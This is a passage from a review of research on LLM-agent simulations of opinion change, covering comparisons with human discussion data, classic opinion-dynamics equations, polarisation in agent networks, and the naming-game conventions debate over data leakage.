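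The models' rankings of the comments showed no relationship to the human rankings. Average Kendall's τ ran from −0.04 to +0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement. Three comments make three pairs, and τ is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by three. This is only weak evidence against the models, because people disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, and a short questionnaire may not be enough to predict such preferences. Each model also tended to prefer the same comments whoever it was playing, which is a clearer fault. A simulated town may therefore show one argument persuading everybody when real residents would split over it.

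Removing demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference in the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested without them, but the starting opinion was essential. When the models had to guess it from the rest of the profile, all six got the distribution wrong, and their final opinions were also significantly off. Pohl and colleagues infer a risk of "simulation drift". Each round starts from the opinions produced in the previous one, so even a simulation that begins with real survey answers may soon be working from unrealistic ones. They tested only one round, so how fast the drift builds up is still unknown.

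### People and agents in groups

Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison of groups in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*. Six humans, six agents, or three of each played games in which they debated a topic and tried to reach a consensus. The agents blended in and stayed on topic better than people did, but human players found them less convincing and less confident than other humans. Agents and humans also differed on several measures of behaviour.

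James He, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, an online society of 33,299 chatbots. They found that communities formed around a shared language and, among the bots that mostly used English, around similar content. The researchers call this homophily, the human tendency to associate with similar others. The result about content is more informative, because a shared language would group users together even if they had no preference for people like themselves. It shows that similar chatbots cluster, but not that they cluster as strongly as people do.

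Proma and colleagues tested the strength of both that tendency and social influence. In the human study they replicated, participants rated a statement, saw several other people's answers, could revise their rating, and then chose whom to follow. The agents went through the same steps and saw the same answers as the people they were playing. The researchers measured influence as the correlation between how far the peers' ratings were from a participant's first rating and how far the participant then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, with a maximum of 0.55. The difference from people was significant for eight models. Only Qwen3 4B showed no influence (−0.02).

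Part of such a correlation can arise without any influence, because both quantities subtract the first rating. If Dorothy happens to rate Voss unusually low, her peers' ratings will seem far above hers, and her next rating will probably rise even if they don't influence her. A re-asking control, like the one Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used, would separate this effect from conformity.

When choosing whom to follow, the agents picked people slightly further from their own opinion than the human participants did. The average distance was 0.95 points for people and about 1.14 for the nine models that could complete this step. Agents like these would probably build less divided networks than people, which is a problem for anyone using them to study echo chambers.

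*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest benchmark of human discussion. Yun-Shiuan Chuang, who led the team, also led the 2023 study of agents discussing false claims. The benchmark contains discussions of 107 controversial topics by 697 groups of four Americans, 2,788 people in all. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6 and explained the rating. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different group member. They then gave another private rating. The data include everything each person read from the others, so researchers can put an agent in the same situation.

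Every agent began with one participant's demographics, private rating, explanation and first post. In the main test, the agents then continued the discussion on their own. Chuang and colleagues measured convergence as the change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group, so a more negative number means the members' opinions moved closer together.

| Group | Change in spread, public posts | Change in spread, private ratings |
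| --- | --- | --- |
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on the human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The private opinions of the simulated groups converged more than three times as much as those of the human groups. The difference in the public posts is weaker evidence because it is smaller than the standard errors (0.17 for people and 0.14 for the model). Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' positions, but they moved too far. In one discussion, a participant who distrusted the mainstream news kept saying so to the end. The agent playing that person said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, apparently persuaded by talk of transparency and fact-checkers.

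Further training on the human conversations made three small models behave more like people, including in groups and on topics left out of the training. It also made the news sceptic keep its position. But it slightly overcorrected the private ratings. Errors were also still larger when agents responded to each other's simulated messages than when they responded to the real human ones, as one would expect if mistakes build up over a conversation.

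These findings are also direct evidence about AI agents. Small open models that yield to their peers more readily than people do may agree too early when they work together.

### From single answers to influence

A simulation can predict most people's final opinions correctly while failing completely to predict influence. Suppose that 100 voters rate Voss, read Karim's post and rate her again, and that 20 of them raise their rating by one point while the other 80 keep theirs the same. A simulation that copies the first ratings and never changes them gets 80 of the final ratings right, but it includes no influence. Another simulation that raises the ratings of 20 voters by one point, but picks the wrong 20, gets only 60 final ratings right, even though its average change of +0.2 is correct. A study of influence therefore has to score the changes themselves, both on average and for each person.

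Small errors in influence also grow when a simulation runs for many rounds. If everyone moves a fraction μ of the way towards the group's average in each round, the initial spread s₀ shrinks after t rounds to

s = s₀(1 − μ)ᵗ.

Suppose people move 5% of the way toward the group average each round and agents move 10%. For someone who starts two points from the average, the difference after one round is a tenth of a point, which would hardly show on a five-point scale. After 20 rounds, the human group keeps 36% of its original spread and the simulated group only 12%, so a researcher could easily describe the human group as divided and the simulated group as united.

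The human data need a control as well. Park and colleagues' participants changed about one answer in five over two weeks, although nobody in the study was trying to persuade them. Some of the opinion change seen after a discussion is also ordinary inconsistency, and an agent that changed its opinions by the full amount in response to arguments would be too easily persuaded.

Accuracy on single answers still matters, because Pohl and colleagues' models went wrong whenever they had to guess people's starting opinions. Interviews or a short survey on the topic could supply better starting opinions than demographics do. But Park and colleagues tested their agents on questionnaires, games and experiments, not in conversation with one another, so their scores don't directly measure how those agents would respond to a neighbour. Researchers could interview people, record them in discussions like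 those in DEBATE, and compare the agents with them after every round. Without such a test, a good survey score is a reason to trust only the opinions that a simulated town starts with.

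## Experiments on opinion change in networks of agents

To describe how opinions change when simulated people talk, many researchers use equations that statisticians and sociologists wrote for human groups long before language models existed. In the simplest of these equations, opinions always stay within the group's initial range. The opinions of language-model agents sometimes move outside that range, and several recent experiments try to find out why.

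### Three rules for changing an opinion

In the DeGroot model, which dates from 1974, everyone repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j. Each agent's weights add up to 1. Under fairly mild conditions, the whole group ends up with a single opinion.

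Real groups often don't, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model (1990) accounts for this with stubbornness. Each agent keeps giving some weight to the opinion it started with:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λ) xᵢ(0)

With λ = 1 this is the DeGroot model again, and with λ = 0 nobody ever moves.

In bounded-confidence models, disagreement lasts because agents ignore opinions too far from their own. In the version by Hegselmann and Krause (2002), every opinion within a distance ε counts equally:

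xᵢ(t + 1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

Four agents at 0, 1, 5 and 6 with ε = 1 would settle into two groups, at 0.5 and 5.5, that do not influence each other.

For language models, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* adds a pull towards a fixed opinion b, which is the same for every agent:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λ_avg Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + λ₀ xᵢ(0) + λ_b b

The three λ weights add up to 1. Suppose three agents rate Ellen Voss at 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, and each gives equal weight to all three opinions.

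| Rule | After one round | After two rounds | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeGroot | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, λ = 0.5 | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 2.5, 3, 3.5 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 1 | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Added pull towards 6 (weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2) | 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 3.92, 4.02, 4.12 | 4.9, 5, 5.1 |

The first three rules cannot produce an opinion of 5, because every new opinion is an average of numbers between 2 and 4. With the pull, the group moves past its most enthusiastic member's starting opinion in the second round.

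A single round can also be misleading. After one exchange, the Friedkin–Johnsen and bounded-confidence agents have identical opinions, although the Friedkin–Johnsen rule describes people who hold on to their original view and the bounded-confidence rule describes people who ignore opinions too different from their own.

### The pull of the model's own view

Much of this research follows the pattern of a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, in which agents drifted towards the scientific view. The drift shows a pull towards that view, because if the agents had simply averaged their opinions, giving each other equal weight, the average would have stayed near its starting point. The groups stayed divided only when the agents were given a confirmation bias, an instruction to dismiss contrary views.

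Agents drift in a similar way in political debates, where there is no scientific answer to drift towards. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld et al., 2024) found that agents told to debate from particular political perspectives moved towards the model's own leaning. When the researchers trained the model further to change that leaning, the agents moved towards the new one. This second result is stronger evidence that the model's leaning causes the drift, because the researchers changed the leaning and observed the effect.

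The drift can occur even when the agents don't disagree. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which Erica Coppolillo, Giuseppe Manco and Luca Maria Aiello simulated echo chambers. All the agents started on the same side of a divisive topic, but they moved away from it over several turns of discussion, often towards liberal positions. Standard bias tests, which question one model at a time, did not detect this tendency, so a researcher can't rule it out by giving the model a political questionnaire before the simulation.

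*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* estimates how strong this pull is. It simulated 30 agents posting about climate change, vaccines or gun control over randomly generated networks. Every agent in a run used the same model, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 family. A separate program scored each post between −1 and 1 by comparing it with one text in favour and one against. The researchers fitted eight equations to some of the runs and tested them on others.

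Adding the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88% for Llama and by 56 to 66% for Qwen. It also helped with Gemma, except on climate change, where the simpler equations already fitted well. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours hardly improved the predictions.

Stubbornness, measured as the weight on an agent's starting opinion, also had little effect. It never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding the agents of that opinion. For Llama on gun control, the fitted weights were 0.67 on the agent's current opinion, 0.004 on its neighbours, 0.04 on its starting opinion and 0.29 on a pull towards +0.85. When the equation is run until opinions settle, an agent that began in complete disagreement, at −1, ends at about +0.64, and one that began in complete agreement, at +1, ends at about +0.87. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.23, with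 almost no contribution from the neighbours.

Gemma's agents responded more to their neighbours on gun control than on vaccines. On gun control, they put a weight of 0.16 on their neighbours and 0.17 on the pull. On vaccines, the weight on neighbours was only 0.02. An agent's responsiveness to others can therefore vary by topic, even with the same model.

The term b is a good measure of how much movement ordinary social influence does not explain, but it does not identify the cause. It absorbs anything that moves all the agents in the same direction, which could include the wording of the prompts, habits of phrasing on a topic and errors in scoring the posts, so it would be a mistake to read it as the model's belief.

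### Does averaging ever describe the agents well?

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged the older equations more favourably. Five copies of one model discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, each starting with a different stance, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers wanted a topic the model knew nothing about, although Noah is also the name of a well-known biblical figure. In each round, every agent read the others' messages and posted a new one. A program trained on tweets then scored how positive each message was.

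The Friedkin–Johnsen model described the scores reasonably well for GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, but poorly for Mistral Large. DeepSeek's agents followed plain DeGroot averaging almost perfectly. Agents showed little stubbornness in the fitted equations, where their starting opinions had an average weight of 2% to 18%, depending on the model.

The prompt may explain much of this. In every round after the first, it included the instruction "Combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to the DeGroot rule in plain English. The equation is also flexible, since with five agents it has 25 adjustable numbers, which He and colleagues fitted to 95 observed steps and evaluated on those same steps. And once the agents have converged on one sentiment, almost any averaging rule will predict the next round correctly.

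Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, dispute the result. If agents only average, then no agent's confidence in an answer can rise above the highest confidence any agent had in it at the start. They tested this with three agents that diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. They arranged the agents in a ring, so each saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, and over five rounds the agents revised the probabilities they gave to each disease. The experiment covered ten diseases and three models, with three runs for each combination.

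The agents' confidence in the correct disease repeatedly rose above all of their starting values, most often with Llama 3.1 70B. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with an "anchor", a hidden opinion that keeps pulling the agent toward it whatever its neighbour answers. Their equation is similar to the one with the added pull, but each agent can have its own anchor. They estimated the anchors from two runs and used them to predict the changes in the third. The table gives the average R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and a value below 0 is worse than always guessing the average change.

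| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Diseases for which the anchor predicted best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The anchor equation looked best for all three models on the runs used for fitting. A test on a new run shows that it is clearly needed only for Llama, and that for gpt-oss it mostly fits noise. No equation predicts Qwen or gpt-oss well, so their results give only weak support for averaging and none for anything more complicated.

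Even for Llama, there is another possible explanation. Suppose two doctors start from even odds, examine different evidence, and each conclude that a disease is 60% likely. When they compare notes, both should become more confident, because each has learned of a second, independent reason. Each doctor's odds are 1.5 to 1, so their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. This is outside the range of their initial estimates, even though neither doctor had a hidden opinion. Three copies of Llama that read the same symptoms don't have independent evidence, but they may write as though they do. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having an agent reconsider its diagnosis repeatedly without seeing a neighbour's answer. An anchor would still raise its confidence, but the effect of a second opinion would disappear.

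The two teams also used different tasks and different versions of the models, so their results can both be right. Averaging may describe how agents' opinions change when they discuss an unknown man called Noah, but not when they discuss a question with a correct answer.

Neither result shows that the agents resemble people. He and colleagues present their method as a way to study opinion change when long-term human data are scarce. But if the data are too scarce to check the equation against people, a match between the agents and the equation doesn't show that either resembles people. The equation fits fast and slow convergence equally well with different weights, so the four groups that fit Friedkin–Johnsen might converge much faster than a human group would, as the simulated groups in DEBATE did.

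### A network that splits

In the largest of these experiments, the agents' opinions moved apart. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents discussing party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion in the United States. The main runs used GPT-3.5. Each agent started with an opinion on a five-point scale from left to right, and 40% started neutral. The agents had no age, job or life story.

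In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion. It then decided whether to keep talking to an existing contact, and if it declined, the program assigned it a random new partner. It wrote a message to persuade that partner. Finally, each agent read the messages from its contacts and chose one of the five positions again.

The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Agents also sorted themselves by opinion, and by the end, 48.5% to 88.3% of conversations, depending on the issue, were among agents on the same side. Agents also polarised in runs with newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

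The left-leaning camp was larger on all three issues. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that already agreed with each other. Right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left after talking to another right-leaning agent, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. One supposedly neutral agent wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. Some neutral agents may therefore have taken a side because the model is bad at playing someone with no preference, not because other agents persuaded them.

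Piao and colleagues next had agents check whether what they wrote matched their current opinion and rewrite it until it did. The two camps then came out roughly equal in size. The researchers conclude that interaction causes the polarisation and that the model's leaning only makes the camps unequal. The first claim is plausible, since the network also split without the check. The balanced result is weaker evidence, because telling agents to rewrite anything that conflicts with their current opinion makes it harder for them to change sides, much like the confirmation bias that Chuang and colleagues wrote into their prompts.

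The best evidence for an effect of interaction comes from a different test, in which Piao and colleagues assigned agents random partners or a fixed network instead of letting them choose partners. One camp came to dominate in both cases. Two large camps lasted only when agents could drop contacts they disagreed with.

Averaging doesn't explain why agents who mostly talk to their own side would become more extreme. Piao and colleagues point to argument-accumulation models, in which like-minded people give each other new reasons for their view. If Karim supports Voss because of parking and a friend supports her because of the schools, both leave a conversation with two reasons and may support her more strongly than either did before. In line with this, the agents that became more polarised had accumulated more supporting arguments.

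Once the camps had formed, they were hard to break up. Limiting agents to messages from moderate opponents changed opinions by only about 2%. Adding influencers who sent neutral messages to everyone reduced polarisation by 8.8%, and telling agents to be open-minded reduced it by 11.8%. A campaign against polarisation among real people could not copy this last, most effective measure, because it rewrites the instructions that produce the agents' behaviour.

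In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, an earlier version of the study, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) suggested that its strategies could transfer readily to human communication. The published version drops "human-like" from the title, describes the system as a synthetic testbed, and states that its match to human behaviour needs further validation.

### Why some groups agree and others split

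Chuang and colleagues' study of ten agents and the study of a 1,000-agent network differ in their prompts, partners, topics and models, so comparing them can't explain why one group agreed and the other split. Group size may matter too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. Experiments in which one team changed a single factor are more informative.

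Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied how much contact agents had with those who held the opposing view. Their 100 agents debated the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after every part has been replaced. Each agent began at one end or the other of a seven-point scale. In each debate, an agent could accept its opponent's argument and move one point closer, reject it and move one point away, or ignore it. The researchers built five networks, ranging from one in which agents met only the other side to one in which they met only their own, and ran each setting ten times with Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

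When half of Llama's agents started on each side, most left the extremes within about 20 rounds in the networks with the most contact between the sides, and came to agree that the ship is the same. With complete separation, they changed more slowly and ended up scattered over several opinions. It is unclear why separated agents changed at all, because the published procedure leaves both opinions as they are when two agents already agree. Gemma's agents kept their starting opinions in every network. More contact therefore produces agreement only if the model changes its answer in response to an opponent, which Gemma hardly ever did.

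When Cau and colleagues made a small change to the prompt, telling each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, Gemma's agents also began to change their opinions. With 90 agents initially against the claim and 10 for it, the minority grew substantially only in the network where agents met only the other side. All of a typical agent's neighbours there belonged to the minority, so Gemma's agents may have followed the majority among their neighbours.

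Given the same information, the Llama agents moved towards the minority's view in every network except the fully separated one. Conformity can't explain this, because they did so even in networks where most of an agent's neighbours opposed that view. Cau and colleagues had deliberately given the minority the positive opinion, because earlier research suggested that language models accept positive statements more readily, and the result fits that suggestion. Someone who saw only the final opinions might have attributed the shift to the persuasiveness of the ten agents in the minority.

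*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful experiment on how the topic affects opinion change. It covers more than 10,000 simulated communities, in most of which 32 agents discussed one question for eight rounds. The question was either a competition maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement to agree or disagree with. Agents discussing political statements had personas drawn from profiles of real people, while each agent discussing a maths problem had seen the solution to a different problem. Agents received messages in two groups, one from "friendly" and one from "unfriendly" contacts, and remembered nothing from earlier rounds.

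To describe the results, El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnets. Each agent has an opinion s of +1 or −1, and its neighbours change the probability of its next opinion:

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(a Σ sⱼ + c Σ sₖ + gᵢ), where σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

The first sum covers friendly neighbours j, and the second covers unfriendly neighbours k. The term gᵢ is the agent's own inclination, given its persona and the question. An agent tends to move towards a neighbour's opinion if the weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative. The table gives the fitted weights.

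| Model | Friendly, maths (a) | Unfriendly, maths (c) | Friendly, politics (a) | Unfriendly, politics (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Only GPT-4o mini clearly moves away from unfriendly neighbours, and only on politics. In most other cases, agents move towards neighbours they are supposed to dislike. The repulsion is too weak to keep two opposing camps apart, so most groups that start out undecided drift towards agreement. El and colleagues' agents had to keep reading their opponents, whereas Piao and colleagues' agents could avoid them. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, although nobody has yet given El and colleagues' agents a choice of partners.

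The topic affects where a group ends up. On maths problems, groups switched from a wrong majority answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. Neighbours with the correct answer also had slightly more influence. This may be because each message included a supporting reason and sound reasons are easier to accept, but the equation doesn't include the content of the messages, so it can't be used to test this. On political statements, which have no correct answer, groups drifted to the political right with three of the four models.

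This is the opposite of the leftward drift in Piao and colleagues' network and in the simulated echo chambers. The models, personas and prompts all differ, and any of them could be responsible. The wording of the statements could also be responsible. One example is "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", and if most of the statements were like it, agents that increasingly agreed with whatever a statement asserted would appear to drift rightward. Presenting each statement together with its opposite, as Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did with electric-car subsidies, would settle whether the wording is responsible. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to claim that conversation moves language-model agents in any one political direction.

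The equation predicted an agent's next opinion on new questions with 75 to 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for always predicting no change. Given only the opening opinions, it was 61 to 77% accurate. It worked about as well for a mixed group of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the pattern is not limited to small or old models. The equation is useful to anyone building a team of AI agents who wants to predict whether they will herd. Its accuracy is not evidence about voters, because versions of the same mathematics also describe magnets, nerve cells and flocks of birds. El and colleagues call any resemblance to human opinion change a hypothesis for future work.

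El and colleagues also ran each set-up four times with the same personas, question and network, so only the random choice of words differed. The four runs often ended differently, with a majority holding in one and dissolving or reversing in another. A researcher who changes the prompt or the network and runs the simulation once therefore can't tell whether the change affected the outcome.

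## Experiments on conventions, majority-following and retelling

Language models already have views on topics such as gun control or vaccination from their training, so it is hard to tell how much agents influence one another. Some researchers therefore give agents a choice with no right answer and no political content, such as which letter of the alphabet to use as a name. If a whole population settles on one letter, the agreement should come from the interaction. Models turn out to prefer some letters over others too, but these preferences are small enough to trace step by step.

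### The naming game

The naming game models how a group comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with populations of 24 agents, all using the same language model. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list, usually ten letters of the alphabet, without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt lists its last five interactions, including both agents' choices and the resulting points.

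The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2. It doesn't mention a population or that a different agent plays Player 2 each time. No agent earns anything for agreement across the group. The program shuffles the list of names for every agent at every step, so agents can't agree by always picking the first name.

The table follows one agent in a version of the game with only two names, Q and M. The agent is called Karim here, although agents in this game have no personas. The percentages come from Llama 3.1 70B, but the sequence of choices is invented.

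| Interaction | Chance that the model picks M | Karim plays | Partner plays | Points | Score so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | Q | M | −50 | −50 |
| 2 | 95% | M | M | +100 | +50 |
| 3 | 100% | M | M | +100 | +150 |

Karim's first partner played M and saw Q, so it will switch to Q next time with a probability of 99.5%. If the two met again straight away, they would probably swap names and fail to match again. With new partners, one name can get ahead by chance and then produce more matches. An agent whose first interaction succeeded kept the same name 99.4% of the time.

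Agents agreed on a single name with all four models tested. With three of the models, they did so within about 15 population rounds, a unit of time that scales with the number of agents. With the oldest, Llama 2 70B, they took longer. Several names were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. With Llama 3 70B, agents also agreed in a group of 200 and with all 26 letters on the list.

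### Unbiased agents, biased groups

If Q and M were interchangeable, each would become the convention in about half the runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues checked that agents with an empty memory had no significant preference between them, then ran each population 40 times.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that ended on M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
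| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Chance would very rarely produce results like the three for Llama, but it could produce the one for Claude. If a fair coin is tossed 40 times, the split is 26 to 14 or more uneven about 8% of the time.

The bias appears once agents have a history. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that has failed twice, playing each name once, has an 85% chance of picking M next if its last partner played M, but only a 45% chance of picking Q if its last partner played Q. The two situations are the same except that the names are swapped, so an unbiased agent would copy its partner equally often in both. By the third interaction, agents choose M about 56% of the time overall. M then appears in more successful interactions, which makes agents choose it even more often.

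The agents are therefore unbiased only when their memory is empty. Once they have something to remember, they treat the two names differently. With two names and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a later study by a team that includes all three researchers, records how likely a single model is to choose each name given each of these memories, then simulates the group from those probabilities without calling the model again. The results closely match those of real populations of agents. Testing one model with every possible history can therefore predict the group's bias, which a test with a blank history misses.

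The group still matters because it determines which histories agents experience and how much chance affects the outcome. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" with probability 0.60 in groups of three, 0.72 in groups of ten, 0.98 in groups of 100 and 1.00 in groups of 1,000. A few early coincidences can decide the outcome in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides it every time. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

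The direction of the bias also depends on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", populations running on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the individual preferences were nearly identical. Instruction tuning can't be the only cause of the bias, because it also appeared when Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the memory test on the base version of Llama 3.1. The model had almost no initial preference between two random strings, but by the second interaction it chose one of them 63% of the time.

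### How many holdouts it takes to change a convention

Once a population had agreed on a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced some agents with committed ones that always played the other name. In similar experiments with people, the group switched when committed members made up about 25% of it.

| Model | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
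| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The zero means that a population of Llama 3.1 agents who all remembered only Q drifted to M without any committed agents. Claude, which had shown the weakest preference for M, needed the same number of committed agents to switch in either direction.

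The rows are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 population was twice as large as the others, had a memory of three interactions instead of five, and ran only three times per condition. For the other models, a minority counted as large enough only if it won within 30 population rounds, so a smaller one might have succeeded given more time. The qualitative finding that a stubborn group can overturn a convention once it is large enough resembles the human result. But the threshold ranged from zero to two-thirds depending on the model and the letter, so it can't be used to estimate how many activists a human town would need.

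### Did the models already know the answer?

Chris Barrie and Petter Törnberg disputed the finding within weeks, making two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025). Their first objection is that the agents' convergence is trivial because the simulation code contains the update rule from the classic naming game. Under that rule, two agents that match delete every other name from their lists, which makes later matches on that name more likely.

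Their second objection is data leakage, meaning that a model may reproduce a known result because it was trained on the research describing it. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Agents that appear to develop a convention may therefore only be reproducing what their training data contained about such games.

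In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked eight models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A model that recalled the naming-game literature should have thought of a population, since most of that literature is about populations. They also argue that the strategy the models recommend, locking in the first name that works, would prevent global agreement because different pairs would lock in different names. Leakage also would not explain why committed minorities can overturn a settled convention, or why the preferred name differs from model to model.

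Barrie and Törnberg's objection about the update rule fails in the form they state it. The supplement to the original study describes deleting names only for the theoretical model that the agents are compared with. The language-model agents get a record of recent rounds and can choose any name on the list. Llama 3.1 agents drifted from Q to M, which would have been impossible if they had been restricted to the last name that had matched. The reply confusingly defends the rule as a standard part of the game that was "implemented accordingly".

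A weaker version of the objection still holds, which is that convergence alone is not much evidence of what language models add. The models almost always repeat a success and switch after an early failure, and a population that behaves this way can be expected to converge. The simple theoretical model, which contains no language, produces a similar curve.

The two sides of the leakage debate are partly arguing about different things. The minority reversals rule out a model that recites a fixed ending, and Llama could not have learned from an article on naming games that M beats Q. But neither fact rules out a weaker kind of leakage, in which a model has learned from its training data how a sensible person plays a coordination game, keeping a choice that works and copying the partner when it doesn't. Such an agent would reach agreement and also give in to a persistent minority. The lock-in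 argument works only against a model that never changes its choice after one success. The recognition test is also limited, because a model that can name a game when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by penalizing agents for reaching the familiar result. Suppose agents earn 100 points for choosing different names and lose 50 for matching. With ten names, agents that choose at random would earn an average of 85 points per interaction, while agents that share a convention would lose 50 every time. A population that responds to the rewards should stay divided, while one that reproduces the familiar result regardless of the rewards should converge.

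Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, included such a variant in tests of 12 open models, most of them small. Ten of the 12 formed conventions under the normal payoffs, and Bin Tareaf reports that paying agents to mismatch did not reverse the finding. The paper treats this as a sign of robustness, but the models could equally be following the script that Barrie and Törnberg suspect. Or they may not respond to payoffs. In a bargaining game, one of them accepted 10 points every time, even when refusing would have earned it 40.

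Another of Bin Tareaf's games gives clearer evidence of leakage. In the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, people often stop cooperating in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3 32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were reproducing the usual game's ending.

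Bin Tareaf also corrected a mistake in the benchmark, which had shown every agent the same ten names in the same order. With that shared order, agents in six models agreed after 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect. In the five of those models with a full record, the first 20 interactions were all matches, which looked like pure recall. When each agent got its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still settled on the same name as before, so a shared preference for that name explained part of the agreement.

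Researchers should repeat the mismatch test with the larger models that Flint Ashery and colleagues used, after checking that each model responds to changed payoffs at all. A more conclusive but expensive test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them on text with everything about coordination games and conventions removed. If populations of both converged equally fast, knowledge of the research would be unnecessary for forming conventions. The evidence so far supports the claim that populations of AI agents form conventions and that the model influences which ones, but it doesn't establish that they do so for the reasons people do.

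### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

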